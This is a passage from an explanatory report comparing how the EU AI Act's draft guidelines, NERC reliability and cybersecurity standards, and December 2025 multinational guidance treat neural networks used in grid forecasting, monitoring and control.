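| Warnings of impending outages | No | One precaution among several, and people decide |
| Anomaly detection used to improve later operation | No | A person checks the anomalies |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | Serves cybersecurity alone |
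| Checking photographs of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

The household forecaster of Kong and colleagues would clearly not be high-risk. Neither would a system-wide demand forecaster, because the exclusion covers predictions at transmission, regional and local level. Article 15 would therefore also not apply to the too-steep forecaster that used up the whole reserve in the earlier example.

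The most surprising exclusion is the imbalance forecaster, which predicts the gap between supply and demand under human supervision. The Commission considers its link to harm too indirect for it to be high-risk. It accepts, however, that a malfunction could mislead both the operator and electricity traders and cause poor dispatch decisions, and that this "can affect grid stability, which can lead to malfunctioning in electricity supply".

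### Anomaly detectors on both sides of the line

The examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart. In the high-risk example, software looks for unusual patterns in operating data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. In one excluded example, software looks for such patterns so that an operator can check them. In another, it predicts outages and warns the control room, where staff might switch loads to prevent them.

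People make the decision in all three examples, and the type of data is the same, so neither can explain the difference. Timing may explain part of it, because the Commission mentions future improvements in one of the excluded examples. But the outage warnings are for immediate use, and preventing an outage surely concerns grid stability.

The network from the earlier safety case, which flags insecure states every minute, looks high-risk because it monitors grid stability and supports decisions. It also looks exempt, because its warnings are one safeguard among several and staff decide what to do. A careful provider would treat it as high-risk, but one that wanted to avoid the Act could cite the Commission's example to argue that it is exempt.

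The Commission's argument for excluding outage warnings, that a false warning doesn't create an outage, is also incomplete. The dangerous error in such software is usually a missing warning, as at FirstEnergy in 2003. Staff who have come to rely on the software may not look for the problem themselves.

A similar difficulty arises with software that infrastructure can run without, because the Commission counts this fact in favour of high-risk status in one example and against it in another. It treats the recognition of heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, noting that, like an emergency button, it isn't needed to manage the bridge. It excludes predictive maintenance for roads from the high-risk category partly because the road system can function without it.

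The idea comes from recital 55 of the Act, which describes safety components as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. This description suits a fire alarm but produces an odd result for control software, since a neural network that replaced automatic generation control might fail the test because the grid needed it. The draft's road examples include software that adjusts traffic lights, which suggests that the Commission wouldn't apply the test that strictly. A fast voltage controller would probably be high-risk by analogy, but none of the electricity examples involves software that moves grid equipment.

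### Whether the narrow reading is right

Before the Commission wrote the draft, Eurelectric (2025), the electricity industry's European association, asked for a narrow reading of the high-risk class that would exclude supportive algorithms. It warned that the documentation and logging requirements could make some projects uneconomic and force companies to shut down useful algorithms. Eurelectric represents the companies that would have to pay, but the concern is reasonable. If a utility replaced a good neural forecaster with a worse conventional one to avoid the paperwork, the grid would be less safe.

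A narrow reading also fits how forecasts affect the grid. A day-ahead forecast affects supply indirectly, through a scheduling program, and reserves and several later forecasts can make up for its errors before anyone loses power. A reading that covered every program that could contribute to a shortage would apply to much of the software a utility owns, including spreadsheets that use machine learning.

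The main weakness of the narrow reading is that the draft concentrates on the physical integrity of infrastructure and gives too little weight to people's health and safety. Recital 55, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, covers both, describing safety components as those that directly protect physical integrity "or the health and safety of persons and property". In a blackout, most of the equipment usually survives because relays disconnect it, and the harm comes from people losing heat, light and medical equipment. During the storm of February 2021, Texas grid operators protected the physical grid by cutting off customers. State officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from exposure to cold.

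The Commission is also stricter about products than about infrastructure. Under the chapter on products, software whose failure would endanger people can be a safety component whatever its purpose, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Modulos gives the example of a program that times lift doors for efficiency but could injure someone if it failed. By that logic, an imbalance forecaster whose failure can interrupt the electricity supply would at least deserve closer examination.

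Others object that the definition is too narrow. The Florence School of Regulation reports criticism that it could exempt promising uses of AI such as demand-side management, in which software shifts customers' consumption. In the debate over machinery, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that narrowing the definition further could exclude even AI-supported braking.

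The case for excluding day-ahead forecasters is good, because operators have hours to correct the forecasts and hold reserves to cover errors. The case is much weaker for a 15-minute forecaster, since most power stations can't start in that time, and weaker still for warning software that staff depend on. A better test would be how soon an error could cause harm and what else would prevent that harm.

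European transmission operators must keep the grid secure against the failures on their contingency lists, even when the software they use falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class. If a neural network causes damage, the Act doesn't determine who pays. According to the Florence School of Regulation, the EU's revised product liability rules now cover software, but claims for damage to the electricity network would fall under national laws, which differ.

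### What NERC standards cover

NERC's standards for the North American grid regulate tasks rather than technologies. In the United States, they become binding once FERC approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. None sets a required level of robustness for a neural network, but several would apply to one.

TOP-001 requires transmission operators to make sure that someone assesses the grid in real time at least every 30 minutes, covering both current conditions and the effects of possible failures. The standard doesn't prescribe a calculation method, so a neural security classifier could in principle perform the assessment.

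TOP-010 is the closest to a robustness rule. It requires transmission operators to have a process for judging the quality of their real-time data, showing that quality to control-room staff and dealing with problems. They need a similar process for the analysis in their assessments. IRO-018 sets matching requirements for reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas.

Displaying "not assessed" when the state estimate is too old would help the classifier in the earlier safety case meet these requirements. Comparing the network's stability index with the full simulation would be a good way to measure its quality. However, each operator writes its own criteria. One could demand proofs over the whole range of measurement error, while another could accept any output that arrives on time, and the standard would allow either.

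TOP-010 also requires a separate monitor that alerts operators when their alarm processor has failed, a protection FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. The requirement covers a stalled program well, but not an AI filter that keeps running while hiding a critical alarm.

A neural network that cuts off customers automatically would face more outside review under NERC's rules than the EU's self-assessment requires. NERC treats centrally controlled load shedding for low voltage as a remedial action scheme, an automatic response to specified grid conditions. Under PRC-012, the reliability coordinator reviews such a scheme before it enters service, and planners re-evaluate it at least every five years. They examine what would happen if one component failed or if the scheme operated by mistake.

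PRC-012 suits hardware better than neural networks because a neural network can make a wrong prediction even when no component is broken. Reviewers could ask for evidence about such errors, but the standard doesn't specify a test for them to apply.

### Cybersecurity standards and their limits

NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, apply to computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They would normally cover a voltage controller but not a day-ahead forecaster. They could cover a 15-minute imbalance forecaster if its output went straight to dispatch, although the European Commission's draft exempts such a forecaster from high-risk status.

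When operators decide whether a computer falls under the CIP standards, they must ignore any redundancy in the equipment it affects. The Commission, by contrast, excludes demand forecasting partly because other systems handle safety. NERC's approach is sensible for cybersecurity because an attacker may disable the backup too.

The standards protect the systems around a neural network more than the network itself. They restrict who can access the computer, require operators to manage security updates and suppliers, and control changes to software. After a change, operators must check that the security controls still work, but they don't have to check whether a retrained neural network still gives the right answers.

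The CIP standards also leave a gap in protection against false measurements. CIP-012 protects real-time data sent between control centres, but not readings sent from a substation to a control centre. The attacks that Song and colleagues studied alter bus voltage readings, which often take that route. Other CIP standards make it harder to break into substations, but none requires an operator to find out what the neural network would do if someone succeeded. A falsified forecast from an outside weather company would also reach a demand forecaster without breaching any of these controls.

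NERC standards mostly apply to the high-voltage grid. State regulators would usually oversee a neural network that controls voltage on a local feeder. New York's regulator, for example, ordered utilities to list their uses of AI.

The American rules made in 2026 for data centres treat them as large electrical loads, which can strain the grid by connecting quickly or by switching off together. In July 2024, for example, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia disconnected from the grid after a fault on a transmission line. The rules wouldn't apply to a neural network in a control room, even if its owner trained it in one of these data centres.

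### The December 2025 guidance on industrial AI

The most specific official advice on AI in control systems comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners including agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies set out four principles:

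1. **Understand AI.** Staff should know its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
2. **Consider whether to use it.** The owner should have a good reason for using AI in OT, protect the data and question suppliers about AI inside their products.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Someone has to be responsible for the system, and it needs testing before and after it enters service.
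4. **Embed safety and security.** People should oversee the system, and it should be able to fail without endangering anyone.

If conventional automatic switching can solve a voltage problem, an operator following the second principle might never test a neural network for it.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). This would rule out a language model that cuts off load by itself. It is less clear whether it would rule out assistants like SEA-IT, because an operator may have only seconds to consider their advice.

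The trade publication CyberScoop sums up the recommended design as AI that advises instead of controlling. The plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it a route back in, so an attacker who takes over a cloud-based model can't use it to reach the equipment. Staff should also compare the AI's output with readings from other sensors and keep up their manual skills.

Operators are not legally required to follow the guidance. Its advice on testing is general and sets no error range or failure rate to meet. The guidance is still useful to someone who has to reject a badly designed proposal, because they can cite objections that several governments have publicly endorsed.

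### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | Uses covered | Numerical robustness requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | High-risk systems, including safety components in electricity supply | None, only an "appropriate level" |
| Commission's draft guidelines, May 2026 | No | Deciding which systems are high-risk | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No | Assessing neural networks with formal methods | None, because the user sets the target |
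| NERC TOP-001 | Yes | Real-time assessment of the high-voltage grid | None, but an assessment at least every 30 minutes |
| NERC TOP-010 and IRO-018 | Yes | Quality of real-time data and analysis, and failure of alarm software | None, because operators set their own criteria |
| NERC PRC-012 | Yes | Automatic emergency schemes | None, but planners examine single component failures |
| NERC CIP standards | Yes | Computers that could harm the grid within 15 minutes | None |
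| CISA and partners' guidance, December 2025 | No | AI in operational technology | None |
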